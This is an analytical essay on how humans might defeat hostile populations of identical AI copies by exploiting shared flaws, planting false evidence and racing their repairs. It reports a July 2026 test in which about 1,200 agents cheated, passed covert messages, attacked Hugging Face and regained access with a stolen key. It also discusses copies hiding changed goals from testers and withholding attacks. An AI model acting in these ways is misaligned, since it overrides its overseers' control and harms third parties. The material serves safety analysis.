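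Similarity may not always rise with capability. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense problems and found that failures overlapped most among the weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Two models can fail together just because a question is hard. Nicholas Zinner examined this in an August 2026 analysis for the website Future Shock, which lists "Beacon Bot" as co-author. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, used past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, on Goel and colleagues' measure, was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

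$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is almost zero.

The two figures measure different things, so the drop does not give the exact share of joint failure explained by difficulty. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had enough questions in common to compare. Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions and found a small dependence between model families that difficulty did not explain (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). Goel and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about difficulty because the models in their data were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

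The adjustment can also hide weaknesses that copies share, because it estimates how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan demonstrated this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), using the question sets Kim and colleagues had used. Adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and even reversed some. When they fitted the adjustment to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, but the correlation between them reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough adjustment can explain away any pattern of joint failure.

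Identical copies are the extreme case of shared errors of judgement. If they consulted only one another, they could not tell whether they struggled with a question because of a shared blind spot or because the question was hard.

In a conflict with identical AI copies, the cause of the copies' errors matters less to humans than whether humans make the same errors. Humans gain an advantage from a question that they find easy and every copy gets wrong, even if a statistical adjustment would classify it as difficult, but not from a question that is hard for everyone.

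### Repeated runs of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested copies directly. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and measured each error in powers of ten. Their analysis splits the error of run $k$ on question $j$ into three parts:

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

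The model's overall bias is $\mu$, the additional error all its runs share on question $j$ is $c_j$, and the error specific to one run is $u_{jk}$. Averaging many runs removes only $u_{jk}$.

Errors from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for runs of different models. Some of the correlation comes from the questions and a few faulty reference answers, but the gap suggests that each model also adds errors of its own. Thirty runs with a correlation of 0.906 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs, according to the formula for correlated failures.

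Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways to make teams more accurate:

| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Average thirty runs of one model | 1.7% lower than for one run (median) |
| Let five runs debate for three rounds | 2.1% lower than for one run |
| Raise the temperature for a team of ten | About 1% at most |
| Give each member of a five-model team a different method | 4.6% lower, possibly by chance |
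| Mix five models of similar accuracy | 6.6% lower than their separate teams, but no better than the best of those teams |

Debate reduced disagreement within the teams by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "conformity bias" to describe agents reinforcing one another's errors instead of judging independently. Copies with this bias could persuade one another to agree on a wrong answer.

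All the models in this experiment were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, but larger models do not clearly vary more. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put each decision to a model five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action in all five runs in 93% of scenarios, compared with 48% for Llama-3.3-70B. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of people, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Taking the majority of five runs instead of using one made no measurable difference to the worst errors.

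Giving copies of a model different instructions improves their combined accuracy little more than random sampling does. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) combined three answers from one model to questions about legal documents. Voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points when the three requests were identical, and by between +0.19 and +1.11 points when they differed. A larger sample did not confirm the benefit.

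Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave eight runs of one model different strategies for olympiad mathematics problems. With the same instructions for all eight runs, the model solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average. An equal mix of four strategies solved 38, and two other mixes solved 40. Nitarach concludes that the runs' errors were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated. However, the formula used to calculate the correlation always gives $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ runs, whatever they answer, so the result is no evidence that the errors were independent.

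With 20 attempts, the model found the correct answer to about 45 of the 50 problems at least once, but its best score by voting was 42. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same gap in earlier models. More attempts kept producing correct answers to previously unsolved problems, while majority voting stopped improving before 100 attempts. A few copies in a population might therefore work out the truth, but a vote would not pick them out.

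Adding copies of other models would help only if the copies changed how they counted votes, for example by giving one vote to each model instead of each copy. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of near-identical models contributes about one independent vote but gets one for every member. If 90% of the copies ran on one model, they would outvote the rest even when they all made the same mistake.

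### False evidence that every copy accepts

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, come closest to testing a deliberate deception. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value changed from 100 to 120 and then to 90. Some of the traders were copies of one AI model, and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely.

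The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of false commentary each round, all claiming that the fair-value figure it saw was 25 to 30% too high. This time, the price became less accurate as the number of AI traders increased. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With neutral commentary, every AI trade had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

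In a separate test, Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They made a simple fit of each model's trades to the gap between price and true value, then compared the parts of the trades that the fit did not explain. These unexplained parts were more alike among the more capable models. As with correlated failures, adding traders cannot average out what they have in common. The unexplained part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. The researchers calculated this limit from a formula and did not test it by varying the number of traders in the simulated market.

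The market experiment shows that one false story can mislead a whole population of copies, but its design made the deception easy. Every trader received the same commentary in every round, including an instruction to trade on the lower figure, and no trader could investigate the claim. Zinner's tests of shared false evidence were less encouraging for an attacker. Newer models given the same wrong evidence did not clearly fail together more often than those given differing wrong evidence. Severely conflicting instructions, by contrast, made joint failure about four times as common.

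A forged report might fool a careful person as well as an AI, because false evidence need not exploit an oddity in the weights as a deliberately crafted input does. Humans could still test forgeries on a laboratory copy, as with other attacks, and keep the one it believed most reliably. Other copies with similar information would probably find it about as convincing, though copies that already knew something that contradicted it would be harder to fool.

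Humans could also look for mistakes the copies make even when nobody gives them forged information. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. By the fitted trends, a model would underestimate a quantity of about 200 million by a factor of roughly 3 to 9. If hostile copies had a similar bias, they might underestimate how many people or machines opposed them. But they would probably look up or count such numbers, so the bias would matter most for things they could not observe.

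### What would correct the copies

A second opinion helps most if it comes from a source with different errors. In the voting example, on questions in the blind spot, another copy would repeat the majority's mistake 90% of the time, while a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons would repeat it only 10% of the time. One such sensor could therefore expose more of the copies' errors than a million more votes from copies.

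*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI agents work best in software engineering, where programs can check the results and errors appear quickly. They struggle more in law, where checking takes a qualified person, and in long-term planning, where no one can tell in advance whether a plan is the best one. Copies misled about how a piece of software behaves could run it and find out within seconds, but they might not discover that they were wrong about what humans intend to do next month until the humans act.

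Even plentiful feedback can fail to correct the copies if they produce it themselves. In the simulated market, the AI traders saw the price every round, but once they made up the whole market, their own orders set the price. A low price could then seem to confirm the false story that had caused it. Hostile copies that learned about the world mainly from one another's reports would have the same problem.

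Copies with their own cameras, laboratories and machines would be much harder to deceive for long. In Karnofsky's scenario they would acquire these over time, so false evidence would probably work best early on, while humans still controlled most of the instruments. At that stage humans could tamper with the readings as well as the reports, but they would have to keep the two consistent, and each independent instrument the copies gained would add more readings to falsify.

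## The race between finding a flaw and repairing it

An attack on a shared flaw works only until the copies repair it. Humans could prepare the attack for years, but the copies might respond within hours of its first use. If the attack spread by doubling, repairing the flaw in two hours instead of one could raise the losses from almost no copies to almost all of them. In 2026, AI made it much faster to find flaws in ordinary software, but repairs lagged, partly because people still had to check each report. Copies that repaired themselves would not have to wait for people.

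### The exposure window

Humans have to find a flaw, keep it secret and deliver an attack. The copies then have to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, make a repair and distribute it. The exposure window, $W$, is the total time the copies take:

$$W = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{distribute}}.$$

Any of these steps can be the slow one. It was diagnosis for the agent on Wikipedia and distribution for the machines that Slammer infected.

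Suppose an attack starts with one copy in a million, and the number of affected copies doubles every five minutes. An hour allows 12 doublings, which makes 4,096 copies. Two hours allow 24, which would make almost 17 million, far more than exist, so the growth must slow as unaffected copies become scarce. The logistic curve from the study of infectious images allows for this:

| Exposure window | Copies affected | Share of the population |
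|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 4,100 | 0.4% |
| 80 minutes | about 61,500 | 6% |
| 90 minutes | about 208,000 | 21% |
| 100 minutes | about 512,000 | 51% |
| 110 minutes | about 807,000 | 81% |
| 120 minutes | about 944,000 | 94% |

The copies would gain almost nothing by cutting the window from 60 minutes to 30, but cutting it from 110 minutes to 80 would save three-quarters of the population.

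An attack that doubles its reach every $d$ minutes reaches half of $N$ copies in about $d \log_2 N$ minutes, which is 100 minutes here. The attack's speed and starting point matter much more than the number of copies. At Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, it would reach half of a million copies in under three minutes. At the original speed, starting with 1,000 copies at once would save humans about 50 minutes, and a repair that took an hour would come too late for 80% of the population.

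An attack that humans had to send to every copy themselves would spread at a steady rate instead of doubling. At 1,000 copies a minute, it would reach 60,000 in the first hour, far more than the doubling attack, but only 120,000 after two hours. Direct delivery may therefore work better than a spreading attack if the copies repair themselves quickly, but worse if they take longer.

### When to give up the secret

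Using a flaw gives the copies evidence of it, so humans who find one must choose between using it at once and saving it for a more important moment, when it may no longer work.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this choice for governments that hold secret ways into other countries' computers. An attack's stealth, $S$, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Its persistence, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner waits. The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, so the best policy is to attack only when the stakes reach some threshold. Let $q$ be the chance that they reach it in a given year, $G$ the average gain from attacking when they do, and $w$ the present value of a gain of 1 next year. The attack is then worth

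$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P-S)}.$$

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it is better to delay an attack if it has low stealth and high persistence, and if the highest stakes are rare but very large.

Attacks on hostile AI could easily fit that description. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an attempted takeover, which would be worth 100 to stop, and otherwise there is a minor incident, which would be worth 1 to stop. Suppose also that the attack never works twice ($S = 0$) and that $w = 0.9$. If an unused flaw has a 90% chance of lasting another year ($P = 0.9$), saving it for a takeover is worth about 21.7, while using it at the first opportunity is worth 5.95. Saving it is better as long as $P$ is above about 19%.

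The harder an attack is to detect, the stronger the case for using it early. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, hid its effects from the control panel and avoided detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev think it probably would not have stayed usable for long, because it relied on four secret flaws at once, so its makers also had good reason to use it quickly. Humans could likewise use false evidence early and repeatedly if the copies did not notice they were being misled, but an attack that visibly halted the copies would be worth saving.

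Nobody knows how stealthy or persistent a flaw in an AI model is. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, make a similar complaint about governments' cyberweapons and propose a model with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Past experience with software gives at least a rough idea of how long secret flaws last.

### How long secret software flaws lasted

For RAND, a US research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used flaws that had no public patch. Over half were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

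Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, that reliably predicted whether it would last.

An attacker who can't tell which flaws will last can keep several in reserve. If each of five independent flaws has a 75% chance of lasting a year and a half, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.25^5$, or 99.9%. Flaws in a single AI model might be less independent, because one round of retraining could remove several together, even by accident. Some of the software flaws in the RAND data disappeared because developers rewrote the code without knowing it was dangerous.

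In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stock, and over the full 14 years they found 40%. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% in a different set of flaws, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rate was low because people who develop secret exploits look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws publicly.

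Humans would also need time to turn a flaw into a working attack. In the RAND data this took a median of 22 days, so a flaw they found during a conflict might be of little use for weeks.

These rates bear on an old argument about whether governments should keep such flaws secret. Disclosing a flaw protects the public only a little if outsiders rarely find the same one, but everyone who uses the software is exposed if an enemy does find it. An AI developer that kept a flaw in reserve would face the same problem, because the flaw would also be in the copies that hospitals and banks use. The flaw might also be harder to keep secret, since copies of the model might work inside the company that was hiding it from them.

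### Rediscovery in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find since the RAND study. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in a test called CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Different people now also find the same flaws at the same time. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote that two people reporting the same flaw "never happened before" but now happened daily (quoted in Willison, 2026). His team was receiving five to ten reports a day by April 2026, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier.

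The Linux kernel project now tells people to treat any flaw they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaw around the same time, often on the same day. Willy Tarreau proposed the rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the private security list had become almost unmanageable because people running the same AI tools on the same code were sending duplicate reports.

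If this happened with flaws in AI models, humans could not keep one in reserve for long. Suppose the copies have a 1% chance each day of finding a given flaw themselves. Its chance of lasting a year is then $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%, far below the 19% needed to make waiting worthwhile in the earlier example. Humans would do better to use the flaw at the first opportunity, even against a minor incident.

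The Linux reports may make the problem look worse than it is, because they cover only flaws that widely available tools can find. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin finds two views of software's future reasonable. Defenders might use AI to find nearly every flaw, leaving attackers with nothing, or each new generation of models might find subtler flaws that the previous one missed. The evidence from KataGo supports the second view for neural networks, since nine rounds of attack and defence did not exhaust the variations on a single flaw.

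### Discovery outruns repair

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source projects. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

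*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count of 217 flaws fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report.

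The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing, according to two counts. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's totals for 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Over the next 164 days, about 21 more flaws were reported and 3 more patched each day, so the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between early September and early November, but only 15 more marked "fixed".

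The backlog makes repair look slower than it is, because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review and warns that they may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 did not describe security flaws. The totals also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. There could be many of these, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing has verified at least 129,000 flaws.

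Repair can speed up too. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI tools found more of them.

Anthropic notes that even after maintainers release a patch, many users may not have installed it. Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the rating agency Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

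Much of this delay comes from people. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in reporting flaws. Hostile copies could review flaws themselves, so the delays of 2026 are a poor guide to how long they would take. But Stenberg's results suggest that copies that skipped review might spend hours repairing things that were not broken.

### Filters, instructions and retraining

Copies of an AI model could repair a flaw in several ways, and the quickest repairs are usually the shallowest:

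| Repair | What it changes | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Which inputs reach the model | Minutes, once the copies know what to block | A reworded attack may get past it |
| Changed instructions | What the model reads before the attack | Minutes | The model may not follow them |
| Retraining | The weights | Half an hour to months in the cases described earlier | It may miss variations or cause new weaknesses |

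The size of the repair affects how quickly the copies could distribute it. A filter or a warning takes up a few kilobytes, so it could reach every server almost at once. New weights are much larger. A terabyte of weights, for example, would take about 13 minutes to download to a server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. In the doubling example, the copies could lose about a third of the population during a delay of that length.

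Copies under attack would therefore probably install a filter first and retrain later, if at all. The filter might not be enough if the humans then exploited a different flaw. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* argues that defenders of ordinary software can filter out an attack if attackers use only one flaw, but need to update the whole system to be secure if attackers are likely to switch to others. It also argues that criminals who attack on a large scale usually settle for one reliable exploit per version, because developing another takes work. Humans fighting a hostile AI would have good reason to do that work. They could hold back a second attack until the copies had filtered the first, so that the copies would have to notice and diagnose a new problem.

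Changing a model's instructions is almost as quick as adding a filter and may cover more versions of an attack, but it depends on the model following them. Even with the most specific written warnings against the OpenClaw worm, more than a third of attacks succeeded.

Retraining changes the model itself, but there is little public evidence of how long it takes to repair a large language model this way, or how long the repair lasts. Anthropic's test string worked for months, but it depended on software around the model, so it is not evidence of either. The closest evidence on whether repairs last comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Automated attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.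 An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

The newer version was therefore about three times as easy to attack. Part of the increase may be because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. The result still shows that a developer can lose robustness between versions, even with plenty of time and no conflict under way, though it does not show that a repair failed, because Fable 5.1 was a general update. Hostile copies that retrained themselves in a hurry could also lose robustness.

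The two versions also tended to fail on different kinds of requests, so humans whose old attacks no longer worked could expect a new version to have its own flaws.

### When the copies repair themselves

The copies' greatest advantage would be the number of tests they could run. Suppose that one in 10 billion candidate inputs exploits some flaw and that each copy can test one input a second. A million copies would find such an input in about three hours on average. Humans with 1,000 laboratory copies would need about 116 days. But if the humans had started a year before the conflict, they would already have found about three such inputs.

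A million copies would not search as well as a million independent researchers. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 are duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. More than a fifth of the entries therefore repeated something that Anthropic's models had already found. VulnCheck instead treats the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. That does sometimes happen. An earlier VulnCheck post describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another group, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

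Copies that repeat each other's work waste time, but a shared blind spot could keep them from finding a flaw at all, as happened when KataGo played against itself. This would hinder the search for flaws that no one has exploited yet more than the repair of flaws that a visible attack had already exposed.

Copies might also lack the computing power to retrain. In Karnofsky's scenario, the hardware that runs 300 million copies would need about a year to repeat the original training. If a repair took 1% as much computation, it would take all that hardware almost four days. In an hour, the hardware could do only about 0.01% of the original training computation. That might be enough for a narrow repair, since the Go experiments suggest that blocking a known attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. But the copies would have to stop some of their other work, and an attack on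 the data centres would leave them with less hardware.

The copies might also be reluctant to retrain if they cared about their present goals, because a change to the weights that removes a flaw could also change those goals. Misaligned copies would have particular reason to worry, since their own goals were an unintended result of training. They could test a retrained copy before adopting its weights, but a copy whose goals had changed might hide this to pass. Human developers have the same difficulty, because they also have to judge a model's goals from its behaviour.

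No published research seems to address how AI copies would weigh this risk against the danger of leaving a flaw in place. If they were cautious, they would keep their old weights and rely on filters and instructions. That would help humans who had several attacks in reserve, because the other flaws would remain.

### Humans who search with similar AI

Humans would probably need AI to find flaws in the copies, just as Wang and colleagues used AI to find flaws in KataGo. If they used a model similar to the hostile copies, they might find mainly the flaws that the copies could find for themselves, just as people who use the same tools find the same flaws in Linux. The copies could then repair those flaws before humans could use them. The humans' model might also share the copies' blind spots and miss the flaws that would last longest because the copies couldn't find them.

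A similar model might also be misaligned. It could report attacks that don't work or withhold ones that do. Humans could catch the false reports by testing each attack on a laboratory copy, but they could not easily tell whether the model had withheld any.

Humans could reduce both risks by searching for flaws with methods the copies were unlikely to use. Ablon and Bogart note that automated software testing often finds different flaws from manual analysis. Humans could also train an attacker from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did, so it would not start with the copies' habits. A small program trained this way would be less able than a general-purpose model to understand the conflict and side with the copies.

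## Coordination gains weighed against shared weaknesses

Copies of one AI model can work together more easily than people can, and much of that ease comes from their uniformity, which also gives them shared flaws. Becoming different from one another could protect them, but it would make it harder for them to predict and trust one another. They could limit this loss by varying how they read incoming text or keeping some copies offline, since neither requires changing their goals. Humans may also be able to stop the copies without exploiting a shared flaw. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents cooperated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company's systems. People stopped them by cutting off their access and shutting them down.

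### What copies gain from being the same

A copy can estimate what another copy will do by working out what it would do in the same position. The estimate is only as good as the first copy's knowledge of the other's instructions and history, but people have much less to go on when predicting each other.

Copies can also check quickly that they have the same weights. Each computes a short fingerprint from its weights file, and if the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. A person hiring a stranger has no such test. But the fingerprint doesn't cover a copy's instructions or memory, so a copy with a worm in either would still pass. A dishonest machine could also send a fingerprint it had not computed from its own weights.

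Identical copies have the same skills, so any copy can take over another's work if it has the other's notes. This makes it easy to divide a large job and to replace a copy that fails.

Copies are less certain to share an aim. They all have the same goal if the model learned the goal of helping its side win, but if it learned the goal of succeeding at its own task, a million copies with different tasks may compete for the same computers.

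### Whether similar systems would turn on humans together

According to a 2020 argument, advanced AI systems will probably have similar aims as well as similar designs. Training the first one would cost so much more than running it that most organisations would use copies or adapted versions. Rivals that trained their own would imitate a method known to work, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next one, and this would tend to pass on the first system's aims, good or bad.

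If so, almost all the systems would be safe or almost none would be. Misaligned systems would also have less reason to act too soon. A deceptive system with unusual goals might have to act before its developers replaced it, but one whose replacement would probably share its goals could wait until all the systems were ready. Humans might then never see a failed attempt before the successful one.

The main critic of this argument asked what would be similar across the systems. Developers might use the same algorithms everywhere but fine-tune each system (train it further) for a different job, and the critic expected a system's aims to depend heavily on that extra training. The argument's proponent replied that fine-tuning a very general system mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

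The critic also observed that people are built very alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself. The proponent agreed that AI systems might have such preferences but expected the systems to be far more alike than people are.

They disagreed most about warning signs. The critic thought that early deceptive systems would often be clumsy enough to get caught, however similar they were to one another. Assuming no sudden jump in ability and no solution to the problem in the meantime, the critic put the chance of a very damaging, widely reported failure at 60%, and of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%. Another participant compared the systems to a ship's crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

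### Experiments on choosing alike and choosing differently

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how well copies coordinate when they cannot communicate. The researchers asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group of people answered with no bonus. A second group earned a bonus if their answer matched a randomly chosen partner's, and a third earned it if the two answers differed. The models got equivalent instructions without the money, and each answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions.

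The table gives the share of pairs that chose the same answer:

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at giving matching answers but much worse at giving different ones. They matched partly by changing their answers to suit the task. The models chose 1 only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they were trying to match.

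Individual models differed widely from the averages. When trying to differ from its copy, DeepSeek-R1 matched it only 11% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet matched its copy less often when it was trying to (79%) than when it had no reason to (89%). Telling the models that their partner was an exact copy changed the results by only about two percentage points, so most of the advantage came from similar habits rather than from reasoning about being copies.

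The models could produce many possible answers. When the researchers had each model list 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies matched 12% of the time. When one copy used this method and the other simply tried to differ, they matched 4% of the time, about as rarely as people. Two copies with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently if they follow different procedures.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and naming a colour is very different from planning a conflict. Copies that could communicate could also easily spread out by numbering themselves and each taking the matching place on a list. The results matter most if humans have cut the copies off from one another. The copies might then still converge on one plan but struggle to divide up the work.

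They would also be predictable to anyone who had a copy of the model. If the copies choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two of them match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. This can never exceed the probability of the most popular option, because

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i = \max_i p_i.$$

A match rate of 27% therefore means that at least 27% of the copies choose the most common answer, even while trying to differ. If isolated copies picked hiding places this way, humans could ask a laboratory copy the same question many times, search the place it named most often, and find more than a quarter of the copies. For people, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 4%. The copies' different histories would make their choices less predictable than this.

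The figures also give some reason to doubt that the copies could revolt silently and all at once. If one answer accounts for nearly all the matches, a match rate of 72% means that about 85% of the copies choose it, since $0.85^2$ is about 0.72. In a population of a million, about 150,000 would choose something else. If the question were when to turn on humans, and even a few of those 150,000 acted early, they would expose the rest. Cautious copies might wait when in doubt, but to be sure of acting together they would have to communicate or agree on a signal, and humans could watch for either.

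### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The July 2026 incident began during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks and, while looking for a way to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

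The agents showed several of the advantages expected of copies. They divided up the work, shared tools and made rules for who controlled what. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in.

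But the agents ran on more than one model. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Their cooperation seems to have come from this training and a common obstacle as much as from identical weights. The agents that made sacrifices also had less to lose than it appears, because agents acting as recruiters sought out others that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. And the agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, as the critic in the 2020 debate would have expected.

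The incident also supports the critic on warnings, because these agents did not wait until they could win. However, they were trying to pass a test, not to take over, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a patient deceiver would give itself away. People can also miss a warning. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

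The agents also made a serious shared mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI's version did not do. They passed this belief on to newcomers and spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

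The error came from a misleading but reasonable source, and nobody had planted it. The agents spread it in their messages instead of correcting it. Humans who wanted to mislead hostile copies could hope that a planted error would spread the same way. But here the false belief made the agents more dangerous to a third party, so a deception that wastes the copies' time may still lead them to cause harm.

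### How people stopped the agents

None of the containment steps that OpenAI describes exploited a flaw in the models. The company used ordinary means, and needed two attempts.

Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 4 July, their heavy traffic knocked out the service they were using. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known security holes. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages and built the board they used for the attack.

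Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew when it made the first attempt. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the company had discovered the messages and tried to stop them. OpenAI's later technical report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or grasp its importance. If the later account is right, the first attempt failed partly because people repaired the software without realising how much the agents were cooperating.

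The attack had already slowed by the time OpenAI made its second attempt. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers do not know why. Activity fell sharply, though this was partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Any copy could do a coordinator's job, but it may not know what the other agents are doing, so a population of identical copies can still depend heavily on a few members.

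On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service. OpenAI stopped the tests the next day, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the whole family of research models and had locked away their weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

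Other incidents that summer had a simpler cause. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, models from Anthropic and Meta attacked outside companies during tests because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. TechRadar does not report how those attacks ended.

OpenAI could use ordinary means because it controlled the computers, the credentials and the only known copies of the weights. A shared flaw would be most valuable in Karnofsky's scenario, where the copies run on servers that humans cannot shut down. But the July incident suggests looking first for something else the copies all depend on, such as the single service from which these agents installed software. Copies also need a channel to coordinate through, and cutting it could hinder all of them even if their weights had no useful flaw.

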